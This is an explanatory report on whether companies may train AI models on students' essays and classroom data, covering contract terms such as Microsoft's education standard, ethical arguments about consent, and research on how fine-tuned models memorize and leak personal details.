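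The main exception to the ban on using de-identified data is telemetry. Microsoft may use this technical data to improve its products, but not to profile students or personalize their results. An essay is not technical data, so it would not qualify even with the child's name removed. Records of response times or feature use might qualify. Because the clause prohibits only "generative-model training", Microsoft could argue that it may train other kinds of models on these records, such as one that predicts server failures.

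The safety exception lets Microsoft use student data to detect and prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming and bullying, and to improve a safety classifier, a model that flags dangerous content. Microsoft must use as little data as necessary and prove that each use qualifies. But the exception is most likely to apply to children's most sensitive writing, such as an essay in which a student describes hurting themselves. The safety function may also be part of a larger model. The standard prohibits using the data to improve that model generally, but separating safety improvements from general ones could be difficult.

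On request, a senior Microsoft officer must confirm to the academy each year that no student data was used for training outside the safety exception, and that no "learnings" from safety systems reached other products. This assurance is more specific than the one provided by the national agreement's security audit, but it is still the company's own account.

The ban prevents Microsoft from starting to train on data it collected before signing, but the standard does not require it to withdraw models it had already trained on such data.

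The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it in writing, although a later clause ties its length to the service agreement. Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. The ban on training with data the agreement already covers continues indefinitely, so Microsoft could not train on old essays after the agreement expires. Data it collects after leaving is less protected, unless the district has put the standard's terms into its own contract.

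### How a district gets the protections

*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would, from November 1, cover every district the company works with, whether or not the district acted. However, the text of the protections applies only to customers that have "opted in", and districts can enforce the protections once their agreements include them. Microsoft's fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction standard likewise says that districts "can add" the terms without renegotiating or renewing their contracts.

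A district that wants to be able to sue should therefore add the terms in writing. The academy can enforce the standard against Microsoft, but the district would have to rely on its existing contract until it adds them. The standard covers only educational customers in the United States, so the Irish school in the invented example could not use this process.

### Which Microsoft products count?

The standard applies to generative AI services or features "primarily designed and marketed" for students, teachers and school administrators. It excludes general-purpose products for productivity, communication, search, cloud computing and software development, even when a school buys them. This could be a large gap because students do much of their work in ordinary office software.

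A child could write an essay in Word and store it in OneDrive, which are both general-purpose products. Learning Zone, a classroom program that Sparks says gives teachers a live view of student activity, has a clear educational purpose and should qualify. Copilot Notebooks is harder to classify because office workers can use it too, although Sparks reports that Microsoft pitches it to schools as a workspace built around students' own materials.

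Because the definition covers "features", an educational AI feature inside a general product could qualify even if the product does not. An addendum supports this reading by exempting Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practise presentations, from some limits on data collection. The exemption would be unnecessary if the standard did not otherwise apply to them. But a general assistant that behaves the same way for a student and an accountant would still be hard to fit within the definition.

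The exclusion also matters for other companies' software. A vendor that has not signed the standard might build its writing tool on a model rented through Microsoft's cloud, which is a general-purpose product. A school could see Microsoft's name in the vendor's documents and wrongly assume that the ban covers its students' essays.

Microsoft's ordinary data protection terms still apply to Word and OneDrive, so their exclusion from the standard does not mean that Microsoft trains on the data in them. In the standard's addendum, Microsoft describes itself as a processor that handles school customers' data only on their documented instructions. If the ordinary terms already prevent training, the exclusion matters less in practice, but a district would have to check them product by product and would not get the standard's explicit ban on using de-identified data.

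### How strong is the standard?

The teachers' union calls the agreement "iron-clad", and its president, Randi Weingarten, says it has "real teeth" (AFT's announcement). The text supports these descriptions well, and few school contracts state a training ban so fully. Districts that adopt the terms can end their contracts over serious breaches that Microsoft does not fix, and can seek damages. They can also ask a court to stop prohibited training without waiting for Microsoft to correct the problem.

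The union helped write the standard, so its praise is not independent. Sparks raises doubts about telemetry because de-identified records can sometimes still identify people, especially when a company combines them. The certifications the standard requires mostly concern security and management systems, and Microsoft does not expect to hold the one for AI management until the end of 2027. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate, welcomed the agreement but continued to support the city's one-year ban on most students' use of AI.

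The standard is also weaker than the national agreement on deletion. It gives Microsoft up to 180 days to delete data from its active systems, three times the national agreement's limit. A district can keep the shorter deadline, because the standard does not replace stronger terms in its existing contract. The standard is better than the national agreement on subcontractors. Microsoft must publish a list of them, and districts can object to new ones and cancel the affected product if Microsoft does not resolve their concerns.

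Only Microsoft had signed by September 9, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. The union was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Other companies' terms

OpenAI (2025) signed a student data agreement that bars targeted advertising and requires it to delete student data when the agreement ends. Like the national agreement, it exempts de-identified data from deletion, so OpenAI can keep a de-identified copy after the contract ends. This exemption does not by itself authorize training. The agreement also allows OpenAI to use student data for personalized learning and for recommending products to teachers.

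OpenAI's policy of not training on ChatGPT Edu data is therefore stricter than the deletion clause alone. A district should ask OpenAI to put that policy in the contract and to say whether it covers de-identified data. Google has told schools that it does not train models on students' chats with Gemini, its AI assistant, when the students use school accounts. A district should ask Google whether this also covers de-identified data.

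Anthropic's promise about Claude for Teachers and Khan Academy's promise about the models behind its tutor do not cover what happens to other copies of a child's work that a school or vendor may hold.

MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, has obtained signed "zero data retention" commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a newsletter on school AI tools, The District Filing's *Tool Spotlight* (2026). Under such an arrangement, the model provider does not store prompts or answers after it has delivered the service, so it has no archive of essays to train on later. MagicSchool could still keep its own copies, so a school would need a separate promise from MagicSchool about those. The newsletter advises schools to sign a data privacy addendum before giving students access.

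### The invented vendor under three contracts

Suppose the hypothetical American district could sign any of three contracts with the writing-software vendor. The first lets the vendor use data "to improve our services" without defining the phrase. The second is the unmodified national agreement. The third has the terms of the Microsoft standard, which is open to other AI companies. The table shows what each contract would allow, before any stricter state or federal law applies.

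| What the vendor wants to do | "Improve our services" | National agreement | Microsoft standard's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model for this district on identifiable essays | Probably allowed | Allowed if the district instructs it | Prohibited |
| Train a model for sale on identifiable essays | Disputed | Prohibited without authorization | Prohibited |
| Train a model for sale on de-identified essays | Probably allowed | Allowed for educational products | Prohibited |
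| Send de-identified essays to a provider for its general model | Disputed | Prohibited without permission | Prohibited |
| Keep essays after the contract ends | Depends on other terms | De-identified copies only | Prohibited after the deletion period, with narrow exceptions |

The "improve our services" clause would be the vendor's best argument for version A, in which it trains the model itself, although the district could dispute the meaning of "improve", as it could under FERPA. Whatever the clause meant, FERPA and COPPA would still limit the vendor, because a district cannot sign away federal restrictions. But the vagueness would help the vendor in practice, because the district might never realize there was anything to dispute.

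Under the national agreement, the vendor's easiest option would be to de-identify the essays properly and train a feedback model without asking the district. In version B, it could send the de-identified essays to a model provider that worked as its subcontractor and trained only the vendor's model. The provider could not keep the essays for its own chatbot. If the district were in California, the vendor would also have to offer its de-identification process for review once the new law took effect.

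The Microsoft standard's terms would prohibit both versions, including a private model that the district commissions for its own students, which is the use easiest to defend under FERPA. The terms make no exception for a customer that wants such training. The district could export the essays and hire a different company, but it would lose the simplicity of using one vendor. Families who oppose all training would accept that loss, but a district might not if it wanted better feedback for students whose writing existing models handle poorly.

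If the vendor trained a model in breach of the national agreement or the standard's terms, neither contract would automatically require it to destroy the model. The district could end the contract and demand that the vendor delete the essays, but it would probably need a court order or a settlement to have the model withdrawn from other schools.

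## Ethical arguments for and against reuse

A family can object to a company training a model on their child's essays even if the law and the school's contract allow the training. Some objections concern whether families can really refuse and whether a parent can consent on a child's behalf. Others would remain even if every family agreed. Supporters of reuse mostly argue that better software would help students.

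### Can families refuse?

The doubts in European law about whether consent is freely given also support an ethical argument against reuse. Children have to attend school, and the school chooses the software, so refusing the terms can put a family at a disadvantage. On this argument, agreement justifies a use only if people could have refused without much disadvantage, so a parent's acceptance of school software cannot justify training on the child's work.

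The best reply is that a school can ask separately about using the software and about training AI on pupils' data. In the experiment behind *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), high school students had to complete homework over the winter break but could refuse to let researchers use the data. The researchers told them that refusing would have no academic consequences, and also obtained parents' consent. The software can also work without the training. According to Action Tutoring's *Privacy notice for pupils, parents and guardians* (2026), Anthropic supplies the model for the British charity's AI tutoring but is not allowed to train on pupils' data.

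The objection is therefore only as strong as what students lose by refusing. In the ninth-grade class studied in *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (2025), researchers obtained consent from the school, parents and students for 11 of 15 students, and switched on the voice tutor only for those 11. According to Schoolhouse's *What are the details of the SAT Bootcamp study?*, students who join the free test-preparation course also join a research study, and can opt out only of sharing recordings, transcripts and chats. The course is voluntary, but students who need the help have to accept the research.

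### Parental consent and a child's assent

Parents have authority over their children's affairs because they are supposed to protect their children's interests. But training a model on a child's essay mostly benefits other people, and if the model later reveals something embarrassing, the child suffers the consequences. A parent's consent alone therefore seems insufficient to justify using the essay for training.

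Parents already make decisions with larger consequences than sharing data, such as where a child lives. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Supporting Parental Choice for Student Data* argues that parents know their child's needs best and should have the final say on sharing, if consent is rigorous and informed. This argument is convincing if later harm to the child is unlikely, but weaker if a model can expose private details years afterwards.

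People also disagree about what childhood is for. *Privacy and Paternalism* (Creel and Dixit, 2022) contrasts a view of children as people whom adults must protect with a view of them as developing the ability to make their own choices. A careful parent's consent may be enough on the first view, but on the second the child needs a say as well.

Researchers call a child's own agreement assent. Parents give the legal permission, and assent gives the child a chance to understand the request and refuse it. In the ninth-grade class, two of the 11 students chose not to use the voice tutor even though they and their parents had consented. The invented vendor could tell a nine-year-old that it wants to use the child's stories to build a program that helps other children write, and that saying no will change nothing at school. If the child said no, the vendor would leave the stories out even with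 a parent's consent.

Assent means little if the child does not understand the request. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) argues that students typically know little about how companies store data or make money from it, and that consent is often "nominal rather than informed".

### General comment No. 25

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified. The Committee's general comments interpret the Convention but do not bind governments the way the treaty does. *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the Convention to digital technology but does not discuss model training.

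When an organization relies on consent, the Committee wants the child or parent to give it freely, with enough information, before the organization processes any data. Whether the child or parent should consent depends on the child's age and "evolving capacity", because children gain understanding gradually and unevenly. Children should also be able to withdraw consent, and companies should consider children's views when they develop products.

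The Committee also says that organizations should use children's data only for the purpose for which they gathered it. It allows an exception when using the data in another setting could legitimately benefit the child, such as in a move between school and higher education. The use should then be transparent and accountable, and the child or parent should consent. A model that mainly helps other children does not fit this exception well. A vendor could reply that fresh consent creates a new purpose, but it would still have to address the Committee's call for standards that protect pupils from "commercial exploitation".

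### Withdrawing after training

People should be able to change their minds about an ongoing use of their data. But a model trained on children's essays remains after the essays are deleted, so a parent's right to withdraw means little if the vendor keeps using the model.

One reply is that people can validly agree to something they cannot undo, such as publishing an interview, if they know beforehand that it is irreversible. A vendor could explain the limit on withdrawal, wait a few months before training and leave a withdrawn child's essays out of the next version. *Participation Consent Form Student Design Squad* (2026), which covers a product-testing group run by the education nonprofit New Classrooms, allows time for redaction and parents' review requests. The strength of the remaining objection depends on whether it is technically possible for developers to remove one child's contribution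 from a trained model.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that each social setting has its own norms about who may pass on what. A patient tells a doctor things that the doctor may not tell an employer. Creel and Dixit list five features that define these norms. Applied to an essay in the invented example, they look like this:

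| Feature | Getting feedback | Training a model for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The child | The child |
| Sender | The child | The vendor, from its stored files |
| Recipient | The teacher and the feedback service | The vendor's developers and, in version B, the model provider |
| Type of information | One essay | The same essay in a set of 20,000 |
| Terms of transmission | To help the child learn | To build a product |

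Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are right, because they protect the purpose of the setting. Training a model for sale changes who receives the data and on what terms, so the vendor has to justify it even if no one suffers measurable harm. Zeide and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Learner Privacy in MOOCs and Virtual Education*, warn that data practices in online courses could discourage free expression. A child who expects a company to keep an essay for its own use might similarly choose a safer topic.

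Complying with the law does not answer the ethical objection to reusing children's data. Creel and Dixit give the example of inBloom, a nonprofit platform for pooling student data that complied with FERPA but changed who could see children's records and how they were shared. It closed in 2014 after a backlash.

The vendor's best reply also draws on the theory. MacCarthy (2014) explains in *Student Privacy* that a new practice can depart from established norms if it serves the goals of the setting better. MacCarthy, who was then an executive at a software trade association, cites Nissenbaum's own example of a school considering a new computerized records system. The system would collect and transmit more information, but the school should accept it if it promises to improve learning in a way that fits education's values. Sending the results to employers would need a separate justification.

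A model for the school's own pupils is the easiest to defend under this test, as it is under the GDPR's compatibility test. The vendor still needs evidence that the model improves learning and that ordinary training data would not work as well.

### Who keeps the value?

Children write essays because their school requires it. If those essays improve a vendor's product, the vendor keeps the income and may charge the same school for the improved version. This is unfair if people who supply something valuable deserve a share of the benefit. Consent does not fully answer this objection, because people can freely agree to unfair terms. The Committee similarly warns that children who create content may become "economic actors", which can lead to exploitation.

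The vendor could reply that each child supplies only ten of the 20,000 essays, while its engineers and the developers of the base model do most of the work. That is a good reason not to pay each family much, but it doesn't rule out returning something to the group, such as a discount for contributing schools or a model published for anyone to use. Paying families directly could make it harder for poorer parents to refuse. To judge the bargain, a district would need to know how much the essays improved the product and who gained from it.

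### Better tools for students

Developers have a good reason to train AI models on children's work if models trained mostly on adults' language serve children worse and schools will use them anyway.

Some evidence for this comes from *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether software could tell who was speaking in eight mathematics classes. A standard voice-based method was right only 39 percent of the time. Adding clues from the transcripts raised accuracy for students to 50.3 percent. Background noise also made the task difficult, and students spoke for less than two seconds at a time on average, so these results do not show how much of the error came from the speakers' age.

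A general model used for tutoring may behave like a helpful assistant and do too much of the student's thinking. *TutorMoments-Preview* presents 462 de-identified transcripts, annotated by teachers, for research on this problem. It also reports that better prompts made existing models adapt to learners substantially better, so a company may be able to get part of the benefit of fine-tuning without training on students' data.

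Developers can also reuse older material. *SimClass* (2025) describes simulated classroom audio built partly from an existing collection of 393 hours of speech by 1,371 elementary students. This avoids recording another class but still relies on real children's voices. The case for new data is strong only if the data improves a model noticeably more than these alternatives do.

Supporters can go further and argue that students have a duty to contribute. Each student benefits from software that earlier students' work improved, and adding an essay takes almost no effort, so it is fair to expect everyone to take part. The argument is strongest when the model is a public resource. If a company sells the model only to schools that can afford it, many contributors will get nothing back.

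### The children who would be missing

A model trained only on the work of children whose families consent could serve other children badly. Consent to audio recording in the eight classes that Chrzan and colleagues studied ranged from 50 to 100 percent, so half of one class could be missing from the training data. If families who distrust the school or cannot read the form are less likely to agree, their children may get the least accurate feedback. On this view, a vendor should include everyone to be fair.

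But that would override the people who refused. A school could first translate the form and contact parents who did not reply, since silence is not refusal. The vendor could then ask more schools to take part. The argument also holds only if the missing children write differently in ways that affect the model, which the vendor could test by comparing the model's performance across groups of students.

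Leaving a child's data out can be difficult. Chrzan and colleagues worked with group recordings and needed a way to identify the speech of students who had not consented so that they could anonymize it. A vendor with separate essay files could simply skip those students' files.

### Use that harms nobody

Some people think a use of information is acceptable unless it causes harm, a view MacCarthy calls the harm approach. If nobody can connect an essay to the child who wrote it, training on the essay seems to harm no one, so on this view the vendor should not need permission.

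One objection to the harm approach is that people can wrong a child without causing harm, as when someone secretly reads a child's diary and tells nobody. Another is that de-identification protects individuals but not groups. Clarke (2026), in *Logged In, Left Behind*, points out that a model trained on de-identified student data still learns real students' patterns and reproduces them in classrooms. For example, if teachers had marked one group's dialect as bad English, the model might learn to do the same. The harm approach also assumes that de-identification works, which is doubtful for personal essays.

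### Research collections as a test

Researchers have assembled many collections of classroom and tutoring transcripts, usually without a product to sell. If careful handling can resolve the objections to reuse, it should do so for these collections.

Some of these projects obtained specific permission. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) reports that parents and teachers agreed to let researchers keep de-identified mathematics lessons for future research. *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), which describes software for analysing such transcripts, adds that they agreed to public sharing. This is much better than hiding permission in a software contract. But "future research" is a broad phrase, and a parent who agreed to studies of teaching may not have expected anyone to train a language model on the transcripts.

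In 2026, the National Tutoring Observatory, a US research project, released 4,654 mathematics tutoring transcripts from UPchieve, a nonprofit that offers free online tutoring to low-income middle and high school students. In *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) hope the wider project will support the training of large language models. They explain their de-identification in detail but do not say whether students or parents agreed to the release. UPchieve may have obtained some form of permission, but outsiders cannot judge whether it answers the objections about consent without knowing how it was obtained.

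The Observatory uses two models to find names, ages, schools, addresses and other identifiers. The models found 97.7 percent of these details in 100 transcripts they had not seen before. Software then replaces the details with realistic substitutes, which keeps the conversation readable and makes any missed name hard to tell from the substitutes. But the list of identifiers does not cover events in a student's life. These are probably more common in essays than in mathematics chats, so the method would protect the invented vendor's students less well.

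Children can also appear in data that researchers collect about someone else. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers transcribed online tutoring sessions with middle school students from a dozen schools. The researchers were studying the tutors, so the students were not research subjects.

Access rules can limit how data is reused. The Observatory plans to open its data to researchers, educators and developers, subject to controls. People who download *MathMentorDB (labeled subset)*, a set of chats from a public mathematics community, must promise not to identify anyone and not to build models that expose identities. New Classrooms keeps raw recordings for its own staff and contractors, shares redacted ones with vetted researchers and may put redacted transcripts in public datasets. OpenStax, an educational publisher, lists data from its tutoring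 software for analysis inside a secure system, with 1,000-row samples for preview. Such a system makes withdrawal more meaningful than it is for downloaded files, which nobody can reliably recall, because the owner can delete a record before the next study.

These collections only partly answer the objection about value. Anyone who qualifies for access can benefit, but that may include companies building products from low-income students' conversations. Khan Academy shares de-identified data with academic and nonprofit researchers for non-commercial educational research, a use closer to the setting in which students provided the data.

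*TeachLM* (2025) is the project most like the invented vendor's. In it, the tutoring company Polygence trained a model on its own sessions. Polygence relied on its terms of use, told participants at the start of each call that it was recording, respected opt-outs and removed identifying details before training. It also barred its service providers from training on the data. These protections are substantial, but agreeing to be recorded is different from agreeing to let the company train a model on the recording.

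### Opt-in, opt-out, collective decisions and bans

Under an opt-in rule, a company may use a child's work only if the family agrees. This protects families who are busy or never see the form, but it makes the dataset smaller and possibly less representative. Parental permission is the usual rule for research with children, according to *School-Based Research*, guidance from Stanford's ethics board (IRB). *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance* (Langevine, 2026), a policy memo about higher education, proposes requiring opt-in consent for non-educational uses of student data, even if the data is de-identified.

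An opt-out rule produces more complete data because it includes every child whose family does not object, but silence may mean only that a parent missed an email. Schools can also make objecting difficult. US schools may publish basic student details unless parents object, and the World Privacy Forum's *Without Consent* found that some schools require objections by letter and some allow only ten days. MacCarthy suggests opt-in for uses that are likely to cause harm and opt-out for those with large social benefits. That would favour opt-in for a commercial model trained on identifiable essays, and make opt-out easier to defend for non-commercial research on well de-identified ones.

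A district or union can also decide for everyone. It can hire a lawyer, demand audits and bargain for a lower price, none of which a single parent can do. This makes a collective decision the best answer to the objection about value. Districts already make such decisions for research. In the *Collaborative Data Transfer and Use Agreement*, Brown University, Ector County ISD in Texas and the tutoring company FEV Tutor agreed to share data for a study of tutoring. Access 4 Learning Community's *National Research Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024) is a standard contract for research under FERPA's studies exception. But families would still need a way to refuse, because a district may care more about its budget than about one child's privacy, and a teachers' union represents teachers rather than families.

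A ban on training AI models with student data spares families the consent forms and the pressure to sign them. Clarke proposes that Congress stop vendors that receive records as "school officials" from training commercial AI models on student data. A ban makes most sense if families cannot refuse freely and de-identification is unreliable. However, it overrides families who want to contribute, and a broad ban like the Microsoft standard's would also stop a district from commissioning a model for its own students.

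The wording of a ban also matters. ClassDojo's *AI Transparency Note* bars outside AI providers from training on any information from its tutoring service, including de-identified data. The company's promise about its own systems covers only children's personal information, so it does not rule out training them on de-identified sessions.

A district can set different consent rules for different uses. It could commission a model for its own classrooms after a public vote and let any family opt out. It could then require opt-in consent from parents and assent from children before the vendor sold that model elsewhere. The vendor would have to retrain the commercial version without the essays of families who did not agree.

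## Experiments on memorization in small fine-tuned models

Parents have more reason to object to model training if the model could reveal what their child wrote. Researchers test for this by fine-tuning models on records they already hold and checking what the models retain. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered passages of its training text, including contact details.

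A model memorizes when it retains details specific to individual training records, beyond the patterns the records share. A model that gives feedback on essays should learn how teachers respond to a weak conclusion, because that helps with new essays. Ordinary training also pushes it to predict the phone number in one child's essay, even though that doesn't help with other essays.

### How researchers measure leakage

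Suppose one of the hypothetical vendor's essays contains a family's phone number. A researcher can give the model the text before the number and measure the probability it assigns to those digits, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If the number has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the probability of the whole number is 1 in 256. Researchers often report the average per token, here one half, so that they can compare details of different lengths.

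Exposure measures how highly the model ranks the true detail among alternatives. The researcher lists the real phone number with other numbers and orders them by the probability the model gives each one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

With 64 candidates, the true number has an exposure of 6 bits if it ranks first, 4 bits if it ranks fourth and 0 if it ranks last. Exposure is useful for judging the risk from people who already have a short list of possibilities. For example, a classmate who wants to know which of several illnesses a child wrote about needs only a good ranking.

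An extraction rate is the share of details that a model writes out in a given test, so it depends on the prompt and the number of attempts. If a model has a 1 in 256 chance of producing a child's phone number, it will usually fail in one attempt, but someone who tried several hundred times would probably see the number.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The tester must already have the record, so the test recovers no new text.

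All of these measures need a comparison. A model may give "Dublin" a high probability after "I live in" simply because many people live there. Researchers therefore compare the model's training records with similar records it was not trained on, or compare the fine-tuned model with another model.

### What an AUC means for one student

Researchers often summarize a membership test by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the test scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) reached an AUC of 0.775 on Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned it on 8,000 medical exam questions using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

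An AUC can be converted to a normalized score that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation:

normalized score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5| = 2 × |0.775 − 0.5| = 0.55

The formula ignores the sign because a test that reliably ranks training records too low is just as informative once the tester reverses it.

The probability that a particular student's essay was in the training set also depends on where the tester sets the threshold and how likely the essay was to be there before the test, so neither 0.775 nor 0.55 is that probability. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, report an AUC of 0.840 for their test on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on news articles with LoRA. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of records outside the training set, the test detected 17.6 percent of training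 records.

Suppose a test this accurate checks 1,000 essays that a vendor used and 1,000 that it did not. It would flag about 176 of the first group and 10 of the second, so a flagged essay would very probably have been in the training set. But if the vendor had used only 1,000 of 100,000 essays, the test would flag about 176 used essays and 990 unused ones, and only 15 percent of its flags would be right. In both cases it would miss more than four-fifths of the essays the vendor used, so a negative result wouldn't prove to a parent that the vendor had left their child's essay out.

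Membership in the training data matters most when the choice of records reveals something about the children. If a vendor trained a model only on essays by students with dyslexia, anyone who found that a child's essay was in the training data would learn the child's diagnosis. An average score across all records can also hide a few that are easy to identify, and those few could stop the model from counting as anonymous under European law.

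### An experiment on student essays

In the experiment closest to the invented vendor's project, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on a public collection of student essays in which annotators had marked names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and other personal details. Before releasing the essays, the curators had replaced the original details with made-up ones of the same type.

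The researchers divided 6,535 essays at random into two halves and trained a separate model on each. They kept 200 more essays for testing. Most of their essay experiments used the 70-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open research models. The larger version is the same size as the invented vendor's model.

The purpose of the two halves was to separate memorization from ordinary learning. Either model could learn how a student usually signs off an email, but only one had seen a particular student's address. The researchers measured this difference with the target reference advantage (TRA). For a single token, the formula is:

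TRA = log p_target(token | preceding text) − log p_reference(token | preceding text)

The target is the model that trained on the essay, and the reference is the model that trained on the other half. If the target gives a digit a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.1, the TRA is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. For a phone number, the researchers averaged the TRA over its tokens. Patterns found in both halves raise both probabilities, so their effect on the TRA largely cancels out.

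TRA is related to a model's loss, which developers already monitor. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. When both models train in the same way, the expected TRA over all the training tokens equals the expected gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text.

The comparison works only if each person's details appear in only one half of the data. The hypothetical vendor has ten essays from each student, and a child might mention the same sister in several of them. If the vendor split the essays at random, both models could memorize her name, and the TRA would be misleadingly low. The vendor would need to keep all of a student's essays in the same half.

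Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculated four scores: probability, a version of it adjusted for the model's confidence, exposure and TRA. They converted each to a normalized AUC and reported the highest. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 70-million-parameter model scored 0.71, equivalent to an AUC of 0.855. The test essays contained only 48 marked details, so a score of up to about 0.17 could be due to chance.

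Most of the leakage from the essays appeared in exposure and TRA, while the two probability scores stayed close to those of a model not trained on the essays. A model can therefore be unlikely to output a student's phone number but still rank it as more likely than most alternatives.

### What increased memorization

Training for longer made the models memorize more. Developers usually measure the loss on a separate validation set after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the version with the lowest loss. Memorization kept rising beyond the epoch with the lowest loss and levelled off after roughly ten times as many epochs.

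Ustaomeroglu and colleagues created job-application files that each contained secret codes. They compared 35 pairs of models, stopping one of each pair at the lowest validation loss and training the other for longer. On average, the models that stopped early gave codes in their training files 2.6 times the probability of codes in unseen files. For the models that trained for longer, the ratio was 112.

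Smaller datasets also led to more memorization. Among the models that trained for longer, this ratio fell from about 5,500 with 20 training files to 2.7 with 2,198. This was mostly because each record in a smaller set had a larger share of the training and the model had fewer shared patterns to learn, rather than because the model made more passes through the data. The invented vendor's 20,000 essays are about six times as many as either half of the essay collection, which should reduce memorization, but the model would still get extra training on details that a student repeats across ten essays.

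Memorization rose with the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The 70-million-parameter model memorized least at the lowest rate, even though it trained on the essays for nine or ten epochs before its validation loss stopped improving, compared with three to five at higher rates. A vendor that raised the learning rate to finish training sooner could therefore increase leakage.

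Model size had no consistent effect on memorization when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. On the essays, the billion-parameter model memorized the most when every model used the same learning rate, but it memorized less than the smallest model when its rate was one-tenth as high. Claims that small models are safer, or less safe, therefore mean little unless the developer also reports the learning rate and the stopping rule.

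### Why early stopping misses rare details

Early stopping removed much of the memorization but was least effective for rare details. In one test, the researchers mixed 20 files containing a random four-digit number into a training set of 2,000 job applications. A model could learn the number only by memorizing it, because nothing else in the files would help work it out.

When a model trained on the 20 files alone, its validation loss was lowest after one epoch, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixed set, the ordinary files kept lowering the validation loss for about ten epochs, so the model trained on the random numbers about ten times. The 70-million-parameter model then reproduced them seven times as often as after training on the 20 files alone, though results varied widely between runs. The validation loss depends almost entirely on the ordinary records, so it does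 not measure how much the model has memorized from the rare ones.

Student essays have the same problem within each document. Most of an essay is predictable language that a model can usefully learn, while a phone number in it is a few unpredictable tokens. Memorization on the essays rose from the start of training.

A good validation curve therefore does not show that a model is private. In two runs of the billion-parameter model, the validation loss after the first and second epochs differed by less than 0.02, but the versions selected at those two points differed in leakage by about a factor of two. A developer looking only at the loss would have had no reason to choose the more private version.

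### A penalty on memorized tokens

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then used TRA to reduce memorization during training. They trained a reference model on one half of the essays and froze it. While the target model trained on the other half, they added a penalty to each token's ordinary loss:

penalty = w × max(0, TRA − threshold)

The penalty is zero until the target model predicts a token much better than the reference model does. Above that threshold, a weight w of 1 cancels the token's usual effect on training, and a larger weight pushes the token's probability back down. The developer does not have to mark which tokens are sensitive, so the method could help with personal stories, which are harder to find in advance than email addresses. However, the experiment measured only the marked details.

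The method requires the developer to train a reference model first, and consulting that model increases the computation for the main training by up to about a third. The finished model also learns directly from only half the essays. The penalty can fail if a detail occurs in both halves, so splitting the data by student is important here too.

The researchers call the method an empirical defence, meaning that tests support it. They did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

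### Differential privacy and a student with ten essays

Differential privacy, unlike the penalty, provides a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Let M be a randomized training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one record, and S any set of possible finished models. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

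A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, including one essay can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is about 2,981 times. The term δ allows a small departure from these limits, and developers usually set it to a tiny number such as 0.00001.

Developers limit how much each record can affect a training step, then add random noise. They cannot do this only for sensitive tokens, so the model also learns less from unusual but useful examples.

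The formula also limits how many training records a membership test can detect. If a test wrongly flags 1 percent of records from outside the training data, it can detect at most about 2.7 percent of training records when ε = 1. When ε = 8, the calculated limit is far above 100 percent, so the guarantee provides no useful bound at that threshold. Actual attacks may perform much worse than the guarantee allows, so a model with ε = 8 can resist them in experiments even though its formal protection is weak.

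The guarantee is weaker still for a student who wrote several records. Suppose the invented vendor trains with ε = 8 per essay. Removing one essay can change the probability of a result by a factor of e⁸. To remove a student completely, the vendor has to take out all ten of the student's essays, and each removal can multiply the change by e⁸ again:

(e⁸)¹⁰ = e⁸⁰

The student's ε is therefore 80, and the limit is a factor of more than 10³⁴. The standard calculation also raises δ from 0.00001 per essay to a total far above 1, at which point the guarantee excludes no result. The model could reveal everything the student wrote without violating the guarantee, though this does not mean that it does.

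To protect each student rather than each essay, the vendor could treat a student's ten essays as one record, clip their combined effect on the model, and add noise. That would leave 2,000 records instead of 20,000, so the noise would probably harm the model more. Alternatively, the vendor could use a much smaller δ and set ε to 0.8 per essay, which adds up to 8 per student. A vendor that advertises "differential privacy with ε = 8" should say whether the figure applies to an essay or a student.

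### How the defences compared on the essays

Before fine-tuning, the 70-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.91 on the test essays. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to about 3.5. The table shows selected results from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. Lower is better in both columns, and leakage of about 0.17 or less could be due to chance.

| Training method | Loss on new essays | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
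| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training | 3.48 | 0.62 |
| Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens | 3.59 | 0.52 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.36 | 0.21 |
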